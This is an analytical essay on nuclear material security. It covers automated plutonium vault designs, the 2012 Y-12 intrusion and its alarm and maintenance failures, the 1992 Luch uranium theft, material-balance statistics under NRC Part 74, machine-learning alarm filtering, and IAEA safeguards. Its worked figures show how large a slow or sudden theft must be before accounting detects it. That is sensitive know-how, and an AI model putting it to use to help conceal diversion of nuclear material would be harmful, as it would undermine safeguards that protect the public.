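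The reduction in radiation dose is easier to believe because it depends on working times and radiation levels rather than opinions about thieves. Multiplying the dose per transfer by the number of transfers gives a combined quarterly dose of about 107 rem (1 rem is 1,000 mrem) for the guarded vault, 29 for the secure manual one and 4 for the automated one. Operators of the automated vault receive essentially none of its 4 rem, so the people who repair it presumably receive the rest.

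### From handlers to maintainers

The automated vault scores lower than the guarded one in three categories. Its control room gets 5 out of 10 because the security of the whole vault depends on the computer's records and controls, while the guarded vault gets 10 because it has no control room. The automated vault also gets 4 for equipment maintenance and 5 for the openings that repair crews use, compared with 9 and 10 for the guarded vault, which has almost nothing to repair.

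Averaging hides the automated vault's lowest mark, a 4 for equipment maintenance. This is dangerous because a thief needs only one way in. McDuffee and colleagues give the example of a vault that scores 10 for detection, 10 for delay and 1 for deterrence, for an average of 7. They propose a minimum of 4 for each function and 6 overall. This rule would reject the vault in their example, but it could still pass one with very poor control of maintenance, because the minimum applies only after the maintenance mark has been averaged into the detection score.

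The guarded vault's owner has to trust about a hundred people who handle, guard or count plutonium, in jobs that McDuffee and Hamel class as low-skilled. The automated vault needs 14 people, half of them in skilled posts such as computer technician, plus the repair crews. None of the 14 normally touches plutonium. But whoever programs the computer can influence which transfers it permits and what it records, and a guard who may notice a colleague walking out with a can is unlikely to notice a wrong line of code. Maintenance workers also have a legitimate reason to open machinery and switch it off.

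McDuffee and Hamel still scored the automated vault slightly higher for resisting conspiracies, 6 against 5. A theft would need technicians, engineers and others to work together, and they assumed that people with different pay and education are less likely to conspire successfully. They offer no evidence for this, and Ager and his railway contacts conspired successfully in 1855 despite such differences.

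### How a computer releases plutonium

McDuffee and colleagues worked out a detailed example of an automated vault that uses a type of overhead conveyor common in factories. Its trolleys carry tall cylinders, which each hold up to four containers, between 420 storage places and nine stations that connect the vault to the production line.

An operator at a station enters a code and requests a particular material. The supervisory computer checks whether this person may carry out this task at this station at this time. If so, it sends the right cylinder without revealing where it was stored. The operator uses a remote manipulator to take out the container and set it on a scale. The computer records the weight and compares the container and its seal with the inventory. An instrument can also measure the plutonium inside by its radiation. The operator then opens the container and passes the inner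 can to the production line through a rotating plug, and the computer updates the records. If a step occurs out of order, the computer stops the transfer and sounds an alarm in the control area.

A request made for a false reason would still pass, as it would under the schedule of authorised removals in the American rules. The computer also relies on staff to enter the supplier's estimate of each delivery and the identity of the cans and seals. It treats the delivery data as temporary until a measurement confirms them, which gives some protection against a wrong entry.

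Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico built and tested a store with similar controls for the Department of Energy, in a project that began in 1975. *Plutonium Protection System (PPS) Final Report Volume 2* (Miyoshi, 1979) describes storage carousels behind concrete walls and steel doors. Each carousel holds 35 containers on seven levels, and the tested version had room for 280 containers in total. The carousel turns until the right container faces a narrow door, and a bolt then releases only that container.

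Three control centres, each with its own computer, must authorize the release of a container from Sandia's store. The operations and accounting centres receive separate entries for each planned transaction, which must match. In the security centre, a guard compares a live picture of the person at the entrance with a stored photograph and presses "yes" or "no". The guard must also respond to the computer's request to unlock the vault door. Once an hour, the accounting computer requests a full inventory from the vault and checks it for discrepancies. Separating the centres gives some protection against a dishonest programmer, provided that different people program and maintain each one.

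One tamper check was too delicate for the tests. Each container had an electronic memory with a random code, which it would lose if someone opened the container. During a transfer, a hand-held tool powered the memory, and a brief loss of contact could erase the code and make a legitimate transfer look like tampering. Sandia redesigned the contacts, but success still depended on an experienced operator, so the engineers stopped using the codes. They later tried a memory that could keep its code for more than five minutes without outside power, which almost eliminated the problem.

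The radiation check was also limited. Detectors confirmed that a container held plutonium when it entered and when it left, but they did not send their readings to the accounting centre, so staff could not compare the two.

Sandia installed the system at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state, where the plant's own staff carried out every transaction with real nuclear material, according to Rockwell Hanford Operations' *Evaluation report Sandia Plutonium Protection System operational demonstration*. Miyoshi calls the tests successful, though he was writing for the laboratory that developed the system. He describes the system as "not fully automated". People still moved containers between the transport cart and the carousel, and after certain errors or breakdowns an operator had to direct the vault step by step.

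### Reliability and the people still needed

McDuffee and colleagues drew on FMC Corporation's survey of industrial conveyor users for their conveyor vault. The conveyors were available about 99% of the time and took 9.4 minutes to repair on average, but jams were common. Maintenance workers had to be on hand whenever a conveyor was running, and in many plants they walked the entire line once or twice a day. The users and manufacturers agreed that such conveyors "cannot operate unattended".

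The engineers estimated that the vault's conveyor would fail every 15 to 29 hours, or about 210 to 430 times in the plant's 6,240-hour operating year. They put the conveyor machinery on a separate floor above the store to keep repair crews away from the plutonium. Opening the door to that floor cuts the conveyor's power and sounds an alarm, which control staff reset after identifying the crew. If most failures needed a visit, staff would reset the alarm for a legitimate repair about once every working day. After months of this, they may stop checking carefully who is at the door.

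McDuffee and colleagues nevertheless called this vault's maintenance "virtually nonexistent" and scored it 9 out of 10. The vault's total came to 6.0, exactly the minimum they had proposed. The separate floor justifies some improvement on the 4 that the earlier automated design received for maintenance. But if they had judged that this vault also deserved a 4, its total would have been 5.9 and it would have failed.

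Later projects automated different parts of the work. The Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant studied sensors for a plutonium facility, and a related 1997 report covers hardware for a "Continuous Automated Vault Inventory System", whose name suggests automatic counting rather than handling. Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico worked on handling. *Material handling for the Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Material Storage Facility* describes equipment under development for a long-term store, from simple lifting aids to fully automated robots.

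*Fissile Material Storage Vaults*, a 1987 Los Alamos paper, describes plans to equip two new vaults with the automatic stacking and retrieval machines that large warehouses use. Staff would continue working by hand in a third vault because it was smaller and would expose them to less radiation.

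## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium store

In 2012, intruders broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Sensors detected them, but false alarms and broken cameras affected what the guards did next. McDuffee and Hamel treated the armed response as independent of a vault's design, and the break-in gives reason to doubt that.

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Contractors run it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons plants. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012.

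The intruders were an 82-year-old nun and two men, all opposed to nuclear weapons. They broke in at around 4:20 a.m. on 28 July, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). They cut through three fences and reached, but did not enter, the building that stores most of the country's bomb-grade uranium. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that they splashed human blood on the building, painted slogans and struck the walls with hammers.

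### From the first alarm to the arrest

The main official account is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). It found that guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off at the building. One feature of a security device, which the published report does not identify, was not working. If it had been working, guards would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

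The larger failure was in assessing the alarms. An officer at a post inside the building, next to the point of entry, checked the zone with a movable camera. NNSA's procedures allowed only fixed or locked cameras for this task, but the guards' managers believed that movable ones were acceptable. The camera showed two of the intruders, already through the outer fence and cutting the next one, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the viewing glass or gun port beside him.

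A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months. Nobody told officers at the start of a shift which equipment was down, so they often found out only when they tried to use it.

When the hammering started, the guards assumed it was maintenance work. They told investigators that workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The plant's shift office confirmed that roofers and repair crews sometimes worked early in the morning, but said the guards' employer took part in approving such work. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts. Either way, the guards needed a current list of approved night work, because no sensor could have corrected their mistake.

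The first officer to arrive stayed briefly in his vehicle, answering a supervisor's phone call. He said he noticed the intruders only when they walked up and "surrendered". He then let them move about and take things out of their backpacks, without drawing his weapon or securing the area. A supervisor arrived and took control.

### How broken equipment became normal

Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", one level below "critical". The Department of Energy required repairs of critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, and at least one similar site, the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, had classed its cameras as critical. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said the repair target even for critical items was five to ten days, and later conceded that this was only a goal. In routine tests, staff checked that a device was sending a signal but not that all of its features worked,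 and nobody knew how long the failed feature had not been working.

The site relied on compensatory measures instead of repairing faulty equipment. For example, it sent an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded in an area without a working camera. Federal officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they could not press the contractor for repairs while such a measure was in place. Contractor and federal officials received a daily report of faulty equipment but never assessed whether the faults together left an area exposed.

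B&W Y-12 ran the plant and maintained its cameras and sensors, while a separate company, WSI Oak Ridge, supplied the guards who depended on them. Retired Major General Donald Alston, one of three experts the Energy Secretary asked to review the case, told a House Armed Services Committee inquiry (*Nuclear Security*, 2013) that this division of responsibility helped create an atmosphere in which people tolerated lasting faults.

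The maintenance problem worsened when Y-12 began installing a new alarm and access system called Argus, because managers moved maintenance workers onto the project and the repair backlog grew. According to a redacted inspection report by the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security, described in ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), headquarters recommended employing fewer alarm technicians when the site had asked for more. NNSA had also told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because of the new technology, and the guard contractor responded by ending nightly interior patrols while the site's cameras were broken.

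There were warnings before the break-in. In 2005 a review led by Admiral Richard Mies advised federal site offices to check false alarm rates regularly and compare them with the assumptions in their vulnerability assessments. According to a press report quoted in SEJ's *Security Lapses at Nuclear Complex Identified 2 Years Before Break-In*, classified reviews in 2010 found dead cameras and poor maintenance at Y-12. The site still received good ratings, partly because NNSA based them on reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments.

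### One real alarm in 365,000

If a site has 100 alarms a day, its operators will handle about 365,000 in ten years (100 × 365 × 10). If only one of those is a real intrusion, an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9997% of the time but would miss the intruder.

Someone who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year is on duty for about a fifth of the time. In ten years that person would handle about 73,000 alarms, and there would be a four in five chance that the real one came on somebody else's shift. Every dismissal would then appear to have been correct. The operator learns, accurately, that an alarm means an animal, the wind or a worn-out sensor. Training can remind operators to stay alert, but it does not change the odds that an alarm is real.

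Every alarm is still worth checking because missing an intruder could have such serious consequences, but whether anyone can check them all depends on the cameras. Checking 100 alarms a day by camera, at two minutes each, takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the cameras are not working and a guard needs 20 minutes to drive out and look, the same checks take more than 33 hours, which is too much for one patrol working around the clock.

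Operators can also look for patterns, such as alarms from neighbouring sections of fence within a few minutes. If the 100 daily alarms are false and spread evenly over 50 sections, each section gives two a day. After any one alarm, the chance that either neighbouring section will also give a false alarm within five minutes is about 1.4%. Such pairs would occur about 5,000 times in ten years, so a real intrusion that set off two neighbouring sections would be one case in 5,000 instead of one in 365,000. The advantage shrinks if a storm sets off many sections together. After the break-in, Oak Ridge Today reported that NNSA's preliminary findings included inadequate plans for responding to multiple alarms.

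The official reports on Y-12 give the percentage of alarms that were false but not the number per day. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that false and nuisance alarms averaged more than 35% of the alarms operators handled each month from May 2012 to July 2014. The rest were presumably events such as tests and authorised entries. At the House Armed Services hearing, Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee spoke of "hundreds of false alarms a day", but he gave no source. If there were 200 a day and they made up 35% of the total, operators would have been handling an alarm about every two and a half minutes.

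Because of budget limits, Y-12 connected the new Argus system to old sensors and wiring. Argus was also more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%. Its maps were cluttered with parking lots, and its location labels differed from those the operators knew. By October 2011, before the changeover, staff had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical to the system's functions. The project's managers postponed fixing these until after the launch and asked security officials not to raise them at daily meetings.

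### Did the people fail, or the system?

There is a good case that the people failed. The sensors raised the alarm and a camera showed the intruders, but trained guards missed them. Two months before the break-in, a government assessment had found a high probability that the alarm system would detect an intruder. Seven months after the break-in, Representative Mike Rogers, who chaired the Armed Services hearing, said that the only people fired were a few guards.

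Critics of automation blame the system instead. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) traces the weakness of US nuclear security partly to "a fondness for automated security technologies". Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities* quotes a stronger claim, that wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that guards assumed every alarm was false. The official inquiry more cautiously reports a senior NNSA security official's view that false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures "may have led to complacency".

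False alarms plausibly explain why nobody sent an officer promptly and why one officer silenced an alarm without looking. They are a weaker explanation for the officer who had the intruders on screen, although people can overlook what they do not expect to see. They do not explain the first responder's behaviour, because he had three strangers in front of him.

The earlier assessment had covered only the alarm system, but a site's security also depends on how people respond to alarms. Suppose sensors detect 95% of intruders, operators recognise half of those alarms as real, and guards arrive in time for 90% of the recognised alarms. The site stops about 43% of intruders (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9). If more sensitive sensors detect 99%, but the extra false alarms reduce recognition to 45%, the site stops only 40%. A system can therefore pass its detection test and still make the site less secure. On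 this view, the people who accepted Argus with its known faults contributed to the failure as much as the officer at the camera did.

### What changed afterwards

Y-12 halted nuclear operations and moved its enriched uranium into secure vaults. According to the Arms Control Association, NNSA allowed work to resume on 15 August. The site reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in. It later replaced all the perimeter cameras, cleared the backlog of critical repairs, set a 24-hour repair standard, and added patrols and alarm station staff. NNSA ended the separate guard contract, and B&W Y-12 took over the guards in October, making one company responsible for both the cameras and the people who used them.

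The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that during the first follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it. The inspectors had to suspend testing and rewrite the test. Huotari quotes the site's own summary, according to which, by May 2013, it had completed two successful exercises against mock attackers and a review by the Office of Health, Safety and Security had noted improvement. In June 2013, guards waved an unauthorised motorist through the main entrance.

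A site official wrote in Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 wants to have best security in nation's nuclear weapons enterprise* (2013) that false alarm rates had "improved dramatically", but the DOE Office of Inspector General's 2015 audit found that false alarms were still distracting operators. Both may be right, since false alarms can become less frequent and still be a large share of all alarms, and the audit's average includes the months around the break-in. The audit also found that nearly half of the significant faults in the Argus maps were still unresolved, and that the site was using extra staff to make up for the system's shortcomings. One review estimated that a full repair would cost about $300 million, several times what Y-12 had spent on the project, although NNSA said the true cost was unknown.

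### Filtering alarms with machine learning

A classifier could sort alarms before an operator sees them, for example by recognising deer or blowing branches in camera pictures. At the hypothetical site above, a filter that removed 95% of the false alarms would leave five a day. If it let the real alarm through, that alarm would be one in about 18,000. That is 20 times the proportion without the filter, but an operator might still never see a real one.

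The filter will also discard some real alarms. Suppose an operator recognises 80% of real alarms when facing 100 alarms a day, and 95% when facing only five. A filter that cuts the load to five but passes only 90% of real alarms raises the share recognised overall to about 86% (0.90 × 0.95). One that passes 80% lowers it to 76%. The filter helps only if it passes more than about 84% of real alarms, so a buyer who knows only how many false alarms it removes cannot tell whether it will help.

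False alarms are easy to measure because a site produces them every day, but testers have to stage intrusions to measure missed detections. They need about 300 staged intrusions without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that a filter misses fewer than 1% of real alarms. The result applies only to the kinds of intrusion and weather they tested.

Filtering also removes a chance to correct mistakes, because nobody checks an alarm that the filter has deleted. The officer at the camera at Y-12 missed the intruders, but the alarm had at least prompted somebody to look. Ranking alarms by urgency and keeping the low-ranked ones on record for a person to review would be safer, though it would save less work.

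A filter could also hide failing equipment. A sensor that constantly gives false alarms needs repair, but staff may be less likely to fix it once a filter learns to ignore it and the alarms no longer bother them every day. Sites would have to keep counting the alarms the filter rejects. Even without filters, sites can fail to keep this count. A later audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the Hanford site tracked false alarms on the system protecting its nuclear material but not on the one protecting its other buildings, although the department required both.

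## The theft at Luch and the limits of material accounting

The intruders at Y-12 had to cut through three fences, but an employee can take material without setting off any alarm. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from the Luch Scientific Production Association, a research plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He took it in small amounts between May and September, and no one at the plant ever noticed. Potter and Sokova (2002) call the theft the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that was significant for weapons proliferation.

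Smirnov told his story in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. He said investigators found 1,538 grams, which at 90% enrichment contains about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, or roughly an eighteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Inflation had overtaken his salary, and he wanted to replace his refrigerator and stove. He had no buyer and hoped to make at most $500, or two years' pay.

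Police arrested Smirnov at Podolsk railway station on 9 October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*. Smirnov said they had come for some neighbours who had stolen batteries from another factory, and he happened to be standing with them. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports instead that police suspected him of stealing equipment from Luch. In both accounts, nobody was looking for uranium until he told the police what was in his bag. A court gave him three years' probation.

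Luch kept accounts, but it accepted "irretrievable losses" of up to 3% as a normal result of processing. Smirnov took about 1%, so the stolen uranium was indistinguishable from waste in the accounts. If the 1.5 kg he took was 1% of the material, the plant's allowance was about 4.5 kg.

In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, the Sandia analyst Noelle Camp considers the 3% limit unusually high. She also points out that Smirnov worked alone with the uranium and that his job included weighing and accounting for it. She thinks a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. She also suggests that plants set much lower limits on unexplained losses. How low a plant can set its limit depends on how well it can measure its material.

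### The material balance

Accountants of nuclear material work from one equation:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and finds 508 kg at the end. Then 500 + 200 − 190 − 508 = 2 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken the 2 kg, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may have read slightly high when the plutonium arrived. If the closing count had been 513 kg, the result would have been −3 kg, an apparent gain. Since nobody is likely to have smuggled plutonium into the plant, the gain would almost certainly come from an error.

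All four terms rest on measurements that contain errors, so the result is unlikely to be exactly zero even at an honestly run plant. A plant that reported exactly zero every year would warrant an inspection, because someone might be adjusting the records to make them balance.

Random measurement errors partly cancel out. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 1,000 batches of 8 kg, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1%, or 0.08 kg. The error in the yearly total then has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √1,000, or about 2.5 kg. A systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument, affects every batch in the same direction, so it does not cancel. If the 1% error is systematic, the standard deviation for the year is 80 kg.

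An operator with the larger uncertainty has to decide how big a difference should raise an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm must be set at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would set it off only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 90% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.282 standard deviations larger:

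(1.645 + 1.282) × 80 kg = 2.93 × 80 kg ≈ 234 kg

That is about 29 significant quantities. If a thief took one significant quantity, 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

This hypothetical plant is about the size of the fuel plant in the Oak Ridge vault study. The 1% error is an assumption, and better instruments would lower the 234 kg detection threshold in proportion. But even with a 0.1% error, the plant could reliably detect only losses of about 23 kg or more, which is nearly three significant quantities.

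### What more frequent balances improve

Closing the books more often reduces the amount of material in each balance, which also reduces the error. The table applies the same 1% error and 5% false alarm rate to shorter periods and, for now, ignores errors in measuring the stock.

| Balance | Plutonium processed per period | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 90% probability | Expected false alarms a year |
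|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 234 kg | 0.05 |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 19.5 kg | 0.6 |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 4.5 kg | 2.6 |

Monthly balances would therefore allow staff to detect a much smaller sudden theft, and to learn of it within weeks instead of at the end of the year. But they would also cause more false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, the operator would have to raise the monthly threshold, which would increase the detectable loss from 19.5 kg to about 26 kg.

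More frequent balances improve detection only up to a point, because each measurement of the stock has its own error. If the plant always has 500 kg in its equipment and measures it to 1%, each balance includes an independent error of 5 kg at the start and another at the end. The detectable loss is then about 28 kg with monthly balances and 21 kg with weekly ones, and even daily balances would not bring it below 20 kg. Taking stock properly may also mean stopping production and emptying the equipment.

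More frequent balances do much less against a slow theft. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so adding the twelve balances cancels the stocks in between and leaves the yearly balance. If the plant uses the same miscalibrated instrument all year, the uncertainty in that total is still 80 kg. If staff recalibrate it every month and the errors become independent, the uncertainty falls to about 23 kg and the detectable loss to 68 kg. That improvement comes from the recalibration, so a plant that recalibrated monthly but balanced its books once a year would get it too.

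A thief who took 8 kg evenly over a year would remove about 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. With independent errors and a 5% false alarm rate each month, the chance of at least one alarm during the year would be 53%, compared with 46% if nobody had stolen anything, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of theft.

### How the American rules respond

Part 74 of the NRC's regulations addresses this problem by requiring more than an overall balance. *Subpart E—Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (eCFR, text of August 2026) divides the plant into small units and sets a separate test for each kind of material. It applies to most licensees that may hold at least five "formula kilograms" (5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium), but excludes reactors and reprocessing plants, among others.

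| Check | Loss or difference of concern | Required chance of detection | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test in each processing unit | Abrupt loss of five formula kilograms | 95% | Three working days |
| Sampling of sealed items in vaults | Losses totalling five formula kilograms across the plant | 99% | 30 days |
| Sampling of sealed items elsewhere in the inner area | The same | 99% | Three working days |
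| Full physical inventory | More than three standard errors, and more than 200 g of plutonium or 300 g of uranium-235 | Not specified | At least every six months, with results within 45 days |

The first three time limits are for Category IA, roughly the material that is easiest to carry off and use in a weapon. The corresponding limits for the rest, Category IB, are seven days, 60 days and seven days.

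In the 8,000 kg plant, a unit that handled the whole flow would process about 32 kg of plutonium per working day. With a 1% error, its daily balance would have a standard deviation of 0.32 kg, ignoring material left in the equipment. If the operator set the alarm at three standard deviations, the unit would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 1.5 kg, which meets the 2 kg requirement. A single balance every three days would not meet it, because the detectable loss would be about 4.5 kg. The rule therefore gives the operator a reason to use small, frequent balances, which are best at detecting abrupt theft.

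Sampling sealed items with a 99% chance of detecting a loss of five formula kilograms takes a lot of checking. In a store of 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, one can holds that amount, so staff would have to check 99 of the 100 every month. If the same plutonium were split among 1,000 containers of 200 grams, ten would have to go missing to reach that amount, and a random sample of 368 would be enough. Electronic seals and tags could do much of this checking, although the rule requires the operator to verify the items' integrity as well as their presence.

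The tests for a loss of five formula kilograms would not have been designed to find Smirnov's theft, which totalled about 1.4 formula kilograms. For smaller losses, Part 74 requires the operator to investigate any difference in a processing unit that exceeds both 25 grams and three standard deviations, and to analyse the sequence of results for a pattern of losses or gains. This trend analysis is the main provision against slow theft between inventories.

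The six-monthly inventory would also have been far stricter than Luch's allowance. Part 74 requires the standard error of the inventory difference to be below 0.1% of the active inventory, roughly the material that enters the balance. If Smirnov's 1.4 kg of uranium-235 was 1% of that material, the standard error could be at most 0.14 kg, and a difference of more than about 0.42 kg would require an investigation. His theft was more than three times that limit and would still have exceeded it if the active inventory had been twice as large. This assumes that someone other than Smirnov made the measurements.

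The inventory test that works well for a laboratory could miss much larger amounts at the 8,000 kg plant. Over six months, about 4,000 kg would enter and the same amount would leave. Leaving out the opening and closing stocks, 0.1% of the combined 8,000 kg is 8 kg. The test would require an investigation only if the unexplained difference exceeded three times that amount, or 24 kg (three significant quantities).

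Part 74 also regulates measurement. Operators must calibrate instruments against nationally accepted standards, and estimate and correct for each measurement system's bias. If a control measurement is so far from the expected value that chance would produce it only once in a thousand times, staff must stop using that system for accounting until they fix it. Scrap is hard to measure, so if the standard deviation of its measurement is above 5%, the operator generally has to recover the material within six months of the end of the inventory period. A similar requirement to recover scrap at Luch would have left less room for an assumed loss.

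Some of these rules may soon change. *NRC Proposed Rules* (Health Physics Society, 2026) lists Part 74 among the parts that a planned NRC rule on microreactors would affect. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. The NRC says its separate security proposal of June 2026 concerns power reactors, spent fuel stores and holders of protected information, and its announcement does not mention material accounting.

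### The work left to people

Computers can do nearly all the arithmetic in Part 74, but investigating an alarm is harder to automate. The operator must find the "nature and cause" of every accounting alarm within a time limit the NRC has approved for the plant. If the time runs out, the operator must telephone the NRC, normally within 24 hours. Staff may have to re-weigh containers, search equipment for trapped material, or ask a colleague why a form has the wrong date.

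The operator may close the case if a clerical or computational error "clearly was the cause for the alarm", if there is another identifiable cause, or if staff have established that no material is missing. Without this condition, operators would be tempted to blame a typing mistake, especially after a large alarm. If the estimated loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the operator must suspend the related processing, unless stopping would make the investigation harder. A continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff check the records and calculations. The operator must also tell the NRC within 24 hours that the investigation has begun.

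A program could recommend closing an alarm, and this would probably be safe if the cause were an obvious arithmetic error. But the alarm puts the records in doubt, so the program could not establish from them alone that all the material is present. A person or an instrument has to check the material itself.

Part 74 also regulates who produces the records. The accounting staff must be independent of production, and the work of one person or unit must serve as a check on another. Each transfer between areas with different custodians needs signed documents. At least once a year, the operator must arrange an independent assessment of the whole system. The checks must be able to detect false data from any single employee, whatever their position, and from certain pairs of employees who conspire. At Luch, Smirnov both handled the uranium and accounted for it, so a better formula would have helped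 little as long as he supplied the numbers.

### Machine learning on accounting records

A material balance uses totals, but the records behind it also show where each item went, when and in what quantity. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a report for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes how machine learning could use this detail. A program first reduces a plant's past transactions to a few typical patterns. It can do this with principal component analysis, which replaces many related quantities with fewer combinations that preserve most of the variation, or with clustering, which groups similar transactions. The program can then flag a new transaction that does not fit these patterns.

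Suppose a plant usually moves plutonium from its vault to the production line in lots of four cans on weekday mornings. If someone moves one can to a laboratory on a Sunday evening, the books still balance, because the can has only changed places. A pattern-based program could flag the transfer anyway, and a person could ask what it was for.

Baweja and colleagues expect the technique to be especially useful against slow theft, which is hard for a person to spot in a large database. This is plausible when the theft leaves an unusual pattern of movements. But if the only trace is a small loss hidden by measurement error, a program has little more information to use than an ordinary statistical test.

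CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard test for slow losses, keeps a running score of how much better each new observation fits a theft than normal operation, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. In the 8,000 kg plant, with a loss of 8 kg a year and independent monthly errors, the score would rise by an average of only 0.005 a month. It would take around 600 months, or 50 years, to reach a score of 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of theft.

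More kinds of data can shorten the delay in detection. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, simulated an enrichment plant that secretly made highly enriched uranium alongside its normal product. Instead of accounting records, their detection program used the time between shipments and the plant's power consumption. It learned the patterns of six kinds of customer order from 1,000 normal shipments. The simulated plant then made 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium during about one shipment in five. It raised its power use by only about 1% to keep those shipments from being noticeably late.

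Yılmaz and colleagues compared four tests over 1,000 trials. Three examined time and power separately, and none detected the diversion within a reasonable time. The fourth combined the two into the total energy used for each shipment and grouped the shipments by type of order. It detected the diversion much faster at every false alarm rate.

The result is a good argument for combining data, but the simulated signal was strong when compared with normal variation within one type of order. Each diversion raised the energy used by 0.1934 units, more than six times the standard deviation of 0.03. The slow plutonium theft amounted to only a tenth of a standard deviation. The simulation also had only six regular patterns, whereas a real plant has breakdowns, trial runs and customers who change their orders.

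The simulation assumed that no material was diverted during its training period, which a real operator cannot know. If Luch had trained a program on its records from the summer of 1992, the program would have learned the losses Smirnov caused as part of the normal pattern. Training on older records would have avoided this, but the losses would still have been within the range the plant accepted.

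Known thefts are too few to train a program to recognise theft directly, or to measure how often it would miss one, so developers have to use invented cases. According to Baweja and colleagues, the IAEA uses machine learning to generate synthetic accounting and verification data for internal training and for outside researchers developing evaluation methods. Baweja and colleagues recommend regular tests with simulated diversions that vary in method, quantity and duration, including both sudden and slow thefts. Such tests can show that a program detects theft poorly, but a good score is weaker evidence that it works, because the people who invent the test cases may not think of the method the next thief will use.

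False alarms are a more everyday problem. Baweja and colleagues warn that a program may flag legitimate changes in a plant's operations as suspicious, and advise operators to take the operational context into account. A new product, a repair or a rush order can look like an anomaly. If a plant records 50,000 transactions a year and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will have 500 cases to examine, about two every working day. The operator would also have to decide whether each flag counts as an accounting alarm under Part 74, which staff must resolve by a deadline. Staff may be free to ignore other flags, and probably will after a few hundred harmless cases.

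An explanation with each flag, such as "unusual destination for this material", would speed up an investigator's work by providing a starting point that a bare risk score does not. Baweja and colleagues ask for such explanations. They also want operators to keep using their traditional accounting methods alongside the program, because staff who rely on it too heavily could miss a diversion or be distracted by false alarms. An adversary might also tamper with the program to hide a theft, so the researchers recommend strict access controls and logs that people review regularly.

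They also recommend using accounting data only for accounting and keeping it separate from systems that evaluate employees, so that staff don't have every odd transaction counted against them. But an insider may be detectable only if someone connects the losses with whoever was on duty. An operator could normally keep the two sets of records apart and let investigators link them when an alarm remains unexplained. At Luch there was no alarm, so nobody would have linked the records under that arrangement.

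## How safeguards treat purpose, and the case of Iran

Smirnov took uranium from Luch because he wanted money for a refrigerator, but the loss would have been the same if he had wanted a bomb. The rules for inspecting governments follow similar reasoning. IAEA inspectors check whether nuclear material is where a government says it is, and they can report a problem without proving what the government wants the material for.

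The rules come from *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. It is the template for the agreements that countries without nuclear weapons sign under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits them not to acquire such weapons.

### Purposes unknown

Under paragraph 28, inspectors aim to detect in good time if a government diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons, to other explosive devices or "for purposes unknown". The last category matters because inspectors are unlikely to find a bomb or a written order to build one. If 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a plant and the government cannot show where it went, the agency can treat the loss as a possible diversion, even though the plutonium may be in a mislabelled waste drum.

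Paragraph 30 requires inspectors to state how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area and how accurate that figure is. It does not require them to judge the government's motive. The government must describe the purpose of each facility under paragraph 43, and inspectors can then check whether the building fits the description, for example by comparing an enrichment plant's pipework with its design.

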